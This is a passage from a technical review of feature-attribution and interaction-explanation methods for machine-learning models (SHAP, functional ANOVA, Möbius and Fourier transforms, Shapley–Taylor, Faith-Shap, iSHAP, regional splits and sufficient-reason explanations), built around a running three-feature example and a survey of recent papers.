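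The analyst should also check how many of the artificial inputs resemble real data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on data in which two features were never both positive. The model still made confident-looking predictions for inputs where both were positive, by extending the pattern it had learned elsewhere. Interventional SHAP values use such predictions, so two models that agree on all the real data can have different SHAP values. This is a particular concern in engineering, where Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, list highly correlated inputs among the conditions that standard explanation methods often handle badly.

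### Conclusions about the world

An explanation can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the world, because it describes only the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They checked each paper for signs that its authors understood that the explanations describe the model, and recorded problematic sentences where they found none. They judged that 42% of the papers drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model, and another 15% used ambiguous language. Typical claims were that a factor raises or lowers an outcome, or matters more than another. One paper treated SHAP values as guidance on which smartphone features customers prefer.

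About three-quarters of the papers that made such claims had appeared in leading journals, roughly the same proportion as in the whole sample, so peer review at these journals does not seem to have filtered them out. The percentages depend on how the reviewers interpreted the wording, but the mistake is common even by the lower figure.

Ragodos and colleagues show the danger with 5,000 simulated loan applicants, whose approval followed a known linear formula plus random noise. They trained a neural network that classified 86% of test cases correctly, then computed SHAP values for one married applicant with no late payments in the past two years. Late payments had the largest positive attribution and marriage the largest negative one, while in the formula late payments had a negative weight and marriage a small positive one.

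The two contradictions have different causes. The applicant had fewer late payments than average, so a positive attribution is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that late payments help. The attribution for marriage would have been positive under the true formula, so either the network had learned a different relationship or the SHAP estimate was inaccurate. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average, which corrects the first problem but not the second. They recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses about the data, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

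## Writing out the interactions in full

An analyst who finds interactions in a model can give each group of features its own term instead of dividing joint effects among single features. A full decomposition has a term for every feature and every group of features, and the terms add up to the prediction. It preserves every value of the value function, whereas SHAP keeps one number per feature.

### One term for every group

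A functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes the model as a constant plus terms of increasing order:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k) + …

This equation alone does not determine the terms, because moving part of a pair's term into the single-feature terms leaves the sum unchanged. Functional ANOVA therefore adds a rule, which for independent features requires each term to average to 0 over any one of its own features. Both terms of f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 already satisfy this rule, so the formula is its own functional ANOVA decomposition.

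The Möbius transform computes the terms at one input directly from the value function, so it works without a formula for the model. The term for a group S is

a(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a pair, this is the expected output with both features known, minus the two values with one known, plus the value with neither known. At (+1, +1, +1), the small model gives:

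| Group | Calculation | Term |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| x2 and x3 | 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 2 |
| all three | 3 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 | 0 |

The two non-zero terms are the values of x1 and 2·x2·x3 at this input. The transform also shows the interactions behind the zero SHAP values in Fried's model (a − d)·(b − c). When all four features are +1, four pairs of features have non-zero terms, two of +1 and two of −1.

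The terms depend on how the value function fills in absent features. If the analyst sets them to −1 instead of averaging over both values, the small model's constant becomes 1, and the terms become 2 for x1, −4 for x2, −4 for x3 and 8 for the pair x2 and x3. The constant and the terms still add up to 3. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that value functions and decompositions correspond one to one under a mild condition, so a list of terms is ambiguous unless the analyst also states the value function.

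With dependent features, the observational value function can create interactions that the model does not have. Suppose a model returns x1 and the data also contain its proxy x4. When both are +1, the observational terms are 1 for x1, 0.8 for x4 and −0.8 for the pair, while the interventional terms are 1 for x1 and 0 for the rest. Hiabu and colleagues propose a rule for dependent features that differs from the usual extension of functional ANOVA and always leads to the interventional terms. They also show that the full list has a practical use, since deleting every term that contains a protected feature, such as gender, leaves the model's prediction averaged over that feature.

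### Stopping at a chosen order

Most analysts stop at pairs or triples, so they must decide how to handle larger interactions. For single features, four properties uniquely determine the Shapley value: efficiency, linearity, equal treatment of interchangeable features, and a value of 0 for features with no effect. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that these properties no longer give a unique answer once pairs have their own terms. The main methods add different properties to these four.

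- **SHAP interaction values** stop at pairs. A pair's value is its joint effect averaged over the sets of other features that might already be known. Each single feature keeps its SHAP value minus half of its pair values. Without this subtraction, the small model's terms would add up to 5 instead of 3.
- **n-Shapley values**, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced, extend the same idea to groups of up to n features. They equal SHAP values when n is 1, SHAP interaction values when n is 2, and the Möbius terms when n is the number of features.
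- **Shapley–Taylor values**, from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), keep the exact Möbius term for every group smaller than n. They divide each larger interaction equally among the groups of n features inside it. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares these top-order values to the remainder of a Taylor series, which absorbs everything that the earlier terms leave out.
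- **Faith-Shap values** are the terms up to order n that best reproduce the value function over all subsets of features. The fit uses Kernel SHAP's weights, so it matches the average output and the prediction exactly.

A product of four features shows the difference. Let the model be x1·x2·x3·x4, with independent features of ±1, and explain the input where all four are +1. The expected output is 0 until all four features are known, when it becomes 1. The full decomposition has one non-zero term, for the whole group. Stopping at pairs gives:

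| Method | Each single feature | Each pair | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values | −1/4 | 1/3 | 0.053 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0.098 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 0.050 |

The last column is the average error in predicting the expected output when one, two or three features are known. Every row adds up to 1. Splitting each pair value equally between its two features also gives the SHAP value of 1/4 in every row, and the four shared properties guarantee this for any model. Shapley–Taylor correctly shows that no feature has an effect alone, but its pair values predict an output of 0.5 when three features are known, although the true value is 0. Faith-Shap has the smallest overall error, but it gives negative values to features that have no effect alone.

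Tsai and colleagues give an example in which Shapley–Taylor values miss both individual contributions and pairwise interactions. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair subtracts 0.2 because of friction. The full team produces 11 − 55·0.2 = 0, and one person alone also produces 0, so every Shapley–Taylor value up to order two is 0. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19. For a team of five, which actually produces 3, these values predict about 2.8, while the Shapley–Taylor values predict 0.

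Bordt and von Luxburg prove that when no interaction in the model involves more than n features, the n-Shapley, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap values of order n are identical and equal the full decomposition. For the small model, all three methods give 1 for x1 and 2 for the pair x2 and x3 at order two. The proof requires the interventional value function or independent features. In the x4 example, the result fails with the observational value function even though the model has no interactions.

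With n = 1, the theorem means that SHAP values recover each feature's curve in an additive model, even if the curve is far from straight. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this with an additive model of travel data from the US census, and the Kernel SHAP values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. An analyst who does not know the highest order of interaction can raise n by one and see whether the terms change, which happens only if the model contains larger interactions.

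### When a complete list stops helping

With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Many of these terms may be 0, but an exhaustive method still has to compute them. Even ten features can produce a list that is too long to read, as in the bike-rental explanation with 751 non-zero terms.

High-order terms are also hard to estimate. The Möbius term for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 expected outputs. If each has an independent random error of size σ, the term has an error of 32σ. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which contain one interaction of a known order, and used up to a million samples to estimate each expected output. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way interaction reliably, not measure its size precisely. With too few samples, false lower-order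 effects appeared.

Large terms with opposite signs can make a simple model look complicated. Suppose an alarm returns 1 when at least one of ten sensors is on. All ten are on, and the reference input has them all off. Any one sensor is enough to set off the alarm, so v(S) is 1 for every nonempty group. The Möbius terms are +1 for each single sensor, −1 for each pair, +1 for each triple, and so on. In total, 512 terms of +1 and 511 of −1 add up to 1. Every term is correct, but "the alarm sounds if any sensor is on" conveys the same information.

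Bordt and von Luxburg found a similar mismatch between interactions and difficulty in trained models. They measured the average order of a model's terms, weighting each term by its absolute size. This average is 5/3 for the small model. Across four datasets, nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high average orders but tended to be less accurate than additive models. A nearest-neighbour classifier bases each prediction on the most similar training examples, so showing those examples explains the prediction better than listing the interactions.

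### What a signed pair value cannot express

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that the sign of a pair value does not identify synergy or redundancy in three-way parity. Analysts often read a positive value as synergy, meaning that two features achieve more together, and a negative one as redundancy, meaning that they carry the same information. The parity model takes three independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two bits leaves the expected output at ½. The only non-zero Möbius term therefore belongs to all three features together, and it is +½ when the output is 1 and −½ when it is 0.

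Some pair indices return 0 for every pair because they assign the effect to the three-way term. Aghilar and colleagues put Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and high-order n-Shapley values in this group. Others, including SHAP interaction values, return +¼ or −¼ for every pair. Someone who sees only the pair values would wrongly conclude that nothing interacts in the first case, and that the model has three pairwise interactions in the second. The sign of the ¼ depends on the output, positive for 1 and negative for 0, even though the bits work together in the same way in both cases.

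The zeros appear only if the analyst computes the indices up to order three. If the analyst stops at order two, the formulas in Tsai and colleagues' paper give ±1/6 for Shapley–Taylor and ±1/4 for Faith-Shap. The result therefore shows the danger of reading pair values alone more than it shows which indices are good or bad.

Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers for each feature instead of one signed number for each pair of features. They measure how much the model's error falls when a feature becomes known, for every set of other features that might already be known.

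- Uniqueness is the smallest fall in any of these contexts.
- Redundancy is the fall when the feature is the first to become known, minus the uniqueness.
- Synergy is the largest fall in any context, minus the fall when the feature comes first.

For parity, each bit has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of ½. Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to ten attention heads, which pass information between words, in the small language model GPT-2. One head had a slightly negative effect (−0.24) when added alone but a synergy of 1.02, so testing heads one at a time would have missed its importance.

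The three numbers can also mislead. For the small model at (+1, +1, +1), with squared error and a true outcome of 3, x2 and x3 each get 0, 0 and 12, which correctly shows that they help only together. But x1 gets a uniqueness of 2 and a redundancy of 4, although no other feature carries its information. The redundancy arises because the same correction reduces squared error more when the remaining error is large, so learning x1 first reduces it by 6 and learning x1 last by only 2. An exact calculation also needs every subset of features, and sampling only some contexts can overstate uniqueness.

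Aghilar and colleagues say that their theorem proves an exact failure on three-way parity and is "not a universal impossibility statement". They expect the same problem when all of a model's effects are of order three or higher, and say other cases need separate analysis. The full decomposition avoids the problem for parity because its only non-zero term involves all three bits.

### Labels for how a feature acts

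Pair values can be ambiguous even with only two features. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares two models whose inputs are high or low with equal chance. The first returns 1 if either input is high, and both are. The second returns 1 only if both are high, but the second input is low. The pair value is −0.25 for both:

either input is enough: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25

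both inputs are needed: 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

The inputs substitute for each other in the first model, while in the second the low input stops the high one from having an effect. A person deciding what to change needs to know which kind of interaction is present, because lowering one of the high inputs would not change the first model's output, but raising the low input would change the second's.

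Oh separates these cases by comparing a feature's effect alone with its effect in context. The effect alone is the change in output when the feature's actual value replaces the value in a background row. The effect in context is the change when the actual value returns to an otherwise complete input. After averaging over many background rows, the method gives each feature one of six labels:

| Label | How the feature acts |
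|---|---|
| Inactive | It has no relevant effect alone or in context. |
| Standalone | Its effect is about the same alone and in context. |
| Amplified | The other features strengthen its effect. |
| Redundant | Its effect weakens because the other features already supply at least half of what it loses. |
| Gated | The other features weaken or switch off its effect without replacing it. |
| Reversed | The other features reverse the direction of its effect. |

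In the small model at (+1, +1, +1), x1 has an effect of 1 both alone and in context, so it is standalone. The inputs x2 and x3 each have an effect of 0 alone and 2 in context, so they are amplified. In both of Oh's two-input models, the first input has an effect of 0.25 alone and 0 in context, and its label depends on the other input's effect. The first input is redundant in the first model, where the other input's effect is +0.25, and gated in the second, where that effect is −0.25.

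Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on functions with known logic. The method identified the correct mechanism in 86–88% of all cases, 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated cases. Rules based only on a feature's own value and its pair value never separated redundant from gated cases. But when Oh applied the six-label scheme to Shapley interaction values and included the combined attribution of all other features, accuracy was 88–91%. The Shapley terms therefore already contained the information, and the labels made it easier to read.

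On real data, 45–57% of pairs of entries with nearly equal SHAP values received different labels. This figure covers only the 812 entries, out of 3,360, that had a clear label other than inactive, so it does not describe a typical feature. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own, and its interaction effect changed sign at a body mass index of 30.

The labels depend on the smallest effect the analyst considers relevant. When this threshold was a tenth of the output's standard deviation, labels on trained models matched those on the true function in 95% of cases, but at a hundredth, only 60–70% matched. Averaging can also hide an interaction. In (a − d)·(b − c) with all features at +1, every feature has an average effect of 0 both alone and in context, so all four would count as inactive despite their interactions. The average absolute size of the interaction,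 which Oh also reports, is 1 for each feature here and would show the interactions.

### Finding interactions with fewer model calls

Computing a full decomposition takes two steps: running the model to obtain the value function, and turning its values into terms. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reduces the time and memory needed for the second step when computing Faith-Shap. A common implementation builds a table with 4^d entries, which for 20 features would take about nine terabytes. The Faith-Shap formula weights groups only by their size, so Kim and Lee replace the table with a compressed format called a tensor train, processing one feature at a time and keeping two running counts. With 20 features, their method took less than ten seconds. Across six datasets, it was up to 280 times faster than their baseline and used up to 290 times less memory.

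The result is exact, but with 20 features the method still requires the expected output for all 1,048,576 subsets. If each expected output is an average over 100 background rows, the analyst has to run the model about 100 million times. For a language model reading hundreds of words, even one run per subset is impossible.

Methods for larger inputs assume that only a few interactions matter and that most of these involve few features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to explain language models with up to about 1,000 inputs, such as words or sentences. It hides chosen sets of inputs, records the model's output, and searches for the few interactions that explain the changes. The sets follow a pattern from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Here the "message" is the list of inputs in an important interaction.

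SPEX uses a Fourier transform instead of the Möbius transform because it is less sensitive to noise. The Fourier coefficient for a group T of d features is

F(T) = (1 / 2^d) · Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S)

Each coefficient is an average over all subsets, which reduces random errors. With ten features, independent errors of size σ would give an error of σ/32 in each coefficient, compared with 32σ in the Möbius term for all ten features. Once the method has found the large coefficients, it can convert them into Shapley or Möbius terms.

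For long texts, SPEX predicted the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. In a question-answering task with 128 sentences, its most important three-way interaction was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also examined an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model away from the correct answer, which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

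SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) cuts this by a factor of about ten. It trains boosted trees to predict the language model's output based on which words are hidden, then extracts the interactions from the trees. On two tasks, about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to preserve nearly all of the trees' accuracy. The explanations predicted the language model's outputs about 15–25% better than a linear model fitted to the same data.

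The saving relies on a second assumption, that when an interaction is important, smaller interactions among the same features are important too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples from each of two tasks. They took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one feature from each, and more than 80% of the resulting groups also had coefficients among the largest. Part of this pattern may come from the Fourier transform itself. In the small model, the pair x2 and x3 has a Möbius term and neither feature has one alone, but both single features have non-zero Fourier coefficients. The boosted trees performed worse in simulations where large interactions occurred without smaller ones.

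If trees imitate a model imperfectly, the interactions computed from them will be inexact too. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which computes the trees' interactions exactly and can then estimate a correction from the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method that needs many more model calls. Explaining how one image matched a caption took only 2,048 calls.

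The correction does not always help. For interactions of up to k features among n, the variance of its random error can grow like n^(k−1) divided by the number of model calls. With 10,000 calls, this ratio is 0.002 for pairs among 20 features, but 100 for triples among 1,000. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features.

The assumption that few interactions matter can fail even for a model that is easy to describe. The alarm with ten sensors has 1,023 Fourier coefficients of equal size, not counting the constant, so an explanation that keeps 200 of them reproduces only about 20% of the variance. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse. Measuring how much of the variance the explanation reproduces on new random sets of hidden inputs would reveal this failure.

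## Shortening an explanation while keeping the interactions that matter

An analyst can shorten a full list of interactions by giving interacting features a joint entry, by describing different parts of the data separately, or by naming only the features that determine the prediction. Another option is to train a model with few interactions. All four approaches can describe f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 briefly and correctly, but each leaves out different information.

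### Grouping features that interact

Xu and colleagues propose iSHAP, which divides the features into groups and gives each group one number. The best division minimises

( f(x) − Σ v(G) )² + λ · Σ |G|·(|G| − 1) / 2

where both sums run over the groups G, and v is the value function, shifted so that the average prediction is 0. The first part measures how far the groups' separate values are from adding up to the prediction. The second part adds a penalty of λ for every pair of features that share a group, which discourages large groups. At (+1, +1, +1), the small model has five possible divisions:

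| Groups | Sum of group values | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and x3 separately | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| x1; x2 with x3 | 3 | 0 | λ |
| x2; x1 with x3 | 1 | 4 | λ |
| x3; x1 with x2 | 1 | 4 | λ |
| all three together | 3 | 0 | 3λ |

For any λ between 0 and 4, the best division puts x1 alone and x2 with x3. The upper limit depends on the units of the output. If every output were ten times larger, the limit would be 400, so a λ that works for one model may be useless for another.

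Ten features have 115,975 possible divisions, and 20 have about 52 trillion. iSHAP therefore begins with a test that rules out most of them:

1. Draw random rows from the data, and in each row replace every feature, with a probability of one half, by its value in the input to be explained.
2. Run the model on these rows.
3. For each pair of features, sort the outputs into four sets: both features replaced, only the first, only the second, and neither.
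4. Use Welch's t-test to check whether the first and last means add up to the same total as the two middle ones. If they clearly do not, link the pair.

The same model runs are used for every pair. In the small model, the two totals differ by 2 for x2 and x3 and by 0 for the other pairs. A greedy search then starts with each feature in its own group, repeatedly merges the two linked groups whose merger lowers the objective most, and stops when no merger would lower it further. iSHAP then treats each group as a single player and computes Shapley values, which are 1 for x1 and 2 for the pair x2 and x3.

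For the bike-rental prediction with 751 non-zero values, this leaves at most seven entries. Xu and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict survival among 1,540 hospital patients with Covid-19. For a 55-year-old with hypertension and diabetes, SHAP credited hypertension with raising the predicted chance of survival by 7.1 percentage points, although hypertension is a known risk factor. iSHAP grouped it with age and diabetes. The three separate effects added up to 10.2 points, and the interaction added another 18.6. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that, in the model, the two illnesses do less harm at 55 than among the mostly older patients in the data. This is plausible, but the group's value gives only the size of the interaction, so an analyst would have to rerun the model with other ages to confirm it.

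To measure accuracy, the researchers mixed pairs of rows, taking each feature at random from one row or the other, and predicted the model's output by adding up the matching attributions. On a credit dataset, iSHAP's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variance, compared with 60–70% for SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley values. But iSHAP makes no prediction for a mixture that splits one of its groups, so the researchers redrew each mixture until it split none. In the small model, this would exclude every test that takes x2 from one row and x3 from the other. The result therefore shows that group values are accurate when groups stay intact, but not that a reader could predict the effect of changing one member.

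iSHAP also handles overlapping interactions badly because each feature can join only one group. The model x1·x2 + x2·x3 has two pairwise interactions sharing x2. iSHAP must either group one pair and miss the other interaction, or group all three features, which looks like a three-way interaction. In the bike example, temperature is grouped with season and humidity, so the explanation omits the interaction between temperature and month, whose value is −153 in the full decomposition.

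The greedy search can miss larger interactions too. In the model a·b·c with all three features at +1, fixing any two of them still leaves an expected output of 0. Merging a pair therefore doesn't reduce the error, and the search stops with three separate features. An exhaustive search would find the group of three if λ is below ⅓, but Xu and colleagues could run it for at most 32 features within an hour.

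Even the exhaustive search misses interactions that cancel out. In Fried's model (a − d)·(b − c), with all four features at +1, the prediction is 0 and so is each feature's separate value. The objective therefore leaves all four features ungrouped, although the pairwise test links four pairs of them. Analysts should show readers these links as well as the groups.

### Splitting the data into regions

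Fixing one of the features in an interaction can remove it. When x3 is +1, the small model is x1 + 2·x2, and when x3 is −1, it is x1 − 2·x2. Both are additive, so one slope per feature describes each half completely. The summaries that ranked the features in three different ways over the whole dataset now agree:

| Summary, for cases with x3 = +1 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1 | 2 | 0 |
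| Total Sobol index | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Regional methods look for such splits automatically. REPID, from 2022, divides the data so that the individual (ICE) curves within each part become as similar in shape as possible, and GADGET extends the idea to other kinds of effect. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, combine these and several other methods in one framework. For each region, it measures

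disagreement = E[ Σ_j ( full effect of j − pure effect of j )² ]

A feature's pure effect is its effect when no other feature is known, and its full effect is its effect when all the others are known. For the small model, the disagreement between the two is 8, because x2 and x3 each have a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of +2 or −2. Splitting on x3 reduces the disagreement to 0 in both regions, while splitting on x1 leaves it at 8.

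GRANITE builds a decision tree by trying up to 40 split points for each feature, making the split that most reduces the disagreement, and repeating this within each part. It then removes splits that barely reduced the disagreement. For a boosted-tree model of hourly bike rentals, one level of splits left 30% of the original disagreement on test data, two levels left 12%, and three levels (up to eight regions) left 4%. The main split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

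The method can also find regions where features hardly depend on each other. On the same data, three levels of splits removed 97% of the disagreement between ordinary and conditional permutation importance.

Regions work poorly when an interaction changes gradually. Suppose the model is x1·x2, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Dividing the range of x2 into n equal regions leaves 1/n² of the interaction's variance, so reducing it to 1% takes ten regions. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and partly solve it by leaving pairwise interactions in the explanation and splitting only to remove interactions among three or more features. For the bike model, one split on working days was then enough, and readers would see a joint plot of hour and temperature for each kind of day.

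A regional explanation can hide the importance of the feature that defines the regions. In the small model, x3 has an attribution of 0 on both sides of the split, yet changing it moves the case to the other region and changes the output by 4. Splitting on x2 would work equally well, but x2 would then have the attribution of 0 instead. Readers therefore need the splitting rule and the explanations of both regions.

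### Clustering attributions by rank

An analyst can also group cases whose explanations look alike. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, start with a local explanation of every case. They drop the signs, convert the attributions to shares of their total, and compare every two lists with a rank distance based on Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho. The Kendall version is

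distance = Σ w_j · w_k

where the sum runs over the pairs of features that the two lists rank in opposite orders, and w_j is the product of feature j's two shares. A clustering algorithm then picks K typical explanations and assigns each case to the nearest one. The result is a handful of feature rankings, each with the number of cases it represents.

In a test on simulated data, only feature A predicted the class for half of the cases and only feature B for the other half. The method found two clusters, of 953 and 1,047 cases. The typical explanation gave 93% of the importance to A in one cluster and 95% to B in the other. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the method found three clusters. Spore-print colour ranked first for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest.

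Multiplying the shares can make the distance smaller for lists that differ much more. Two lists with shares of 60/40 and 40/60 are 0.058 apart, while lists with shares of 93/7 and 5/95 are only 0.003 apart. The simulation still worked because lists in the same order have a distance of exactly 0.

Dropping the signs is a more serious weakness for finding interactions. In the small model, every case has SHAP values of +1 or −1, so each list becomes three equal shares and the method finds only one cluster. Keeping the signs would separate the cases where x2 and x3 match from those where they differ, which is the interaction.

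### Naming the features that settle a decision

A reader may only want to know which features were enough to produce a classifier's decision. Suppose the small model approves a case when f is positive. The product term always outweighs x1, so x2 and x3 alone determine the sign of f. At (+1, +1, +1), the values of x2 and x3 guarantee approval.

Such a set is an abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, if it guarantees the class for all values of the other features and would stop doing so if it lost any member. An anchor, which the creators of LIME introduced in 2018, only has to make the class very likely. Probabilistic explanations limit the set K to a chosen number of features and maximise its relevance, which Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define as

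P( z has the same class as x, given that z agrees with x on K )

In the small model, x2 and x3 together have a relevance of 1. Every other set of one or two features has a relevance of ½, no better than guessing.

A simple way to find a sufficient set is to start with all the features and remove them one at a time, putting a feature back if the class is no longer certain without it. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, point out that the result depends on the order of removal and may not be the smallest set. There can also be many equally good sets. When all ten sensors in the alarm example are on, any one of them is a complete reason for the alarm. This explanation has one element, compared with 1,023 terms in the Möbius transform, but a reader who sees only "sensor 4 was on" might think that switching off sensor 4 would stop the alarm.

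Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the class for every possible input. For the sign of f, this set is again x2 and x3. A classifier has only one minimal set of this kind, because the set must contain every feature that ever changes the class. For a realistic model, the set may include nearly all the features.

To shorten global explanations, Koriche and Bounia average the relevance over all inputs and look for the best set of at most k features. Adding features one at a time is unreliable. In the small model, no single feature raises the relevance above ½, so the search might well begin with x1. Their method estimates the classifier's large Fourier coefficients and uses them to select features. In the small model, the sign of f equals x2·x3, whose only non-zero coefficient is the one for the pair x2 and x3.

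With high probability, the chosen set is provably within a small margin of the best possible. In tests on neural networks, the method found the best set more often than greedy search did, especially for larger k. The proof assumes that the features are independent and take a limited number of values, and the running time rises steeply with k.

All these explanations discard the size of the output. An applicant who knows that x2 and x3 guarantee approval still can't tell whether the score was 3 or 1. Strict guarantees can also make an explanation long, since even one improbable combination of values can force another feature into the set.

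### Do Shapley values rank irrelevant features too high?

A well-known criticism of SHAP uses sufficient sets. It began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), in which Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that SHAP can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, even when the Shapley values are exact.

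Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it returns −½ if x2 is 0 and 1½ if x2 is 1. At the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant. The average output is ¾, knowing only x1 makes it 1, and knowing only x2 makes it 1¼. The SHAP values are therefore

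φ_1 = ½·(1 − ¾) + ½·(1 − 1¼) = 0

φ_2 = ½·(1¼ − ¾) + ½·(1 − 1) = ¼

All of the attribution goes to the irrelevant feature and none to the one that determines the output. Létoffé and colleagues show that continuous models can have the same problem.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how common such cases are by examining every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 62% of the 65,534 functions and ranked first in 1.9%. The paper's counts imply rates of 10% and 0.16% across all 16 inputs of every function. Trained models are not a random sample of all possible functions, so neither set of figures measures how often SHAP misleads in practice.

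One reply is that Shapley values and sufficient sets answer different questions. Marques-Silva and Huang's main example is a decision tree that returns 1 when the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the tree returns 0. The first feature is irrelevant here because changing it alone has no effect, yet it has the largest SHAP value, 0.17 against −0.12 for each of the others. This value is correct as an average, because learning that the first feature is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. It misleads only someone who wants to know what could change this decision.

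But many readers do want to know that. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that Shapley values don't match the information from adversarial examples, which are changes to the input that alter the class. The objection therefore holds against anyone who takes a SHAP value of 0 to mean "irrelevant" or the highest value to mean "decisive".

It is weaker as an argument against Shapley-based explanations in general, because writing out the interaction resolves the problem in the two-feature example. The full decomposition gives ¼ to x1, ½ to x2 and −½ to the pair, so once x1 is known, x2 contributes ½ − ½ = 0. SHAP hides this by splitting the −½ equally between the two features.

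The critics have since narrowed their claim. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the failures to the usual value function, not to Shapley values themselves. Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected output with a value function that is 1 if a set of features is sufficient and 0 if it is not. The corrected scores are 1 and 0 for the two-feature model, and 0, ½ and ½ for the sign of f. A feature's score is now 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. However, the scores no longer show which way a feature pushed the output or by how much, and for a numerical output the analyst has to decide how large a change in it matters.

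Létoffé and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score on 11 datasets, measuring the overlap between their top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. The comparison cannot show which ranking is more useful. Létoffé and colleagues quote other researchers who defend SHAP by citing its popularity, but popularity cannot show this either.

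### Training a model with few interactions

The approaches so far shorten the explanation of a model that is already trained. An analyst who can choose the model can instead limit its interactions before training, so that the model's own terms are the explanation. An explainable boosting machine uses boosted trees to learn one curve for each feature, then adds a limited number of terms for pairs of features. A neural additive model learns each curve with a small neural network, and newer versions also allow terms for groups of features.

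If the small model were the true process, a model allowed one pairwise interaction could recover it exactly. But a model limited to pairs could not capture any of a process such as a·b·c, and the analyst would see only that it predicts badly. A model with 20 features and all 190 pairs would also need shortening, even though every term is visible.

Sufficient sets can shorten an explanation while keeping the interactions that matter, but interactions make the smallest sufficient set much harder to find. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study neural additive models with verification software, which proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. Without interactions, the software can calculate how much each feature could weaken the decision if it varied freely. The explanation then needs to fix only the features that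 could weaken it most, and the number of verification runs grows in proportion to the size of the model. With interactions, a feature's effect depends on which others may vary. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem is then as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if every interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially.

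They offer two ways around this result. One is to merge overlapping terms into separate blocks. If every block is small, the software can treat each as a single unit and still find the smallest sufficient set. The small model has two blocks, x1 alone and x2 with x3. At (+1, +1, +1), the output is 3, so the decision is safe if the free features can lower the output by at most 3. Freeing x1 can lower it by 2, and freeing x2, x3 or both can lower it by 4. The explanation must therefore fix x2 and x3 but can leave out x1.

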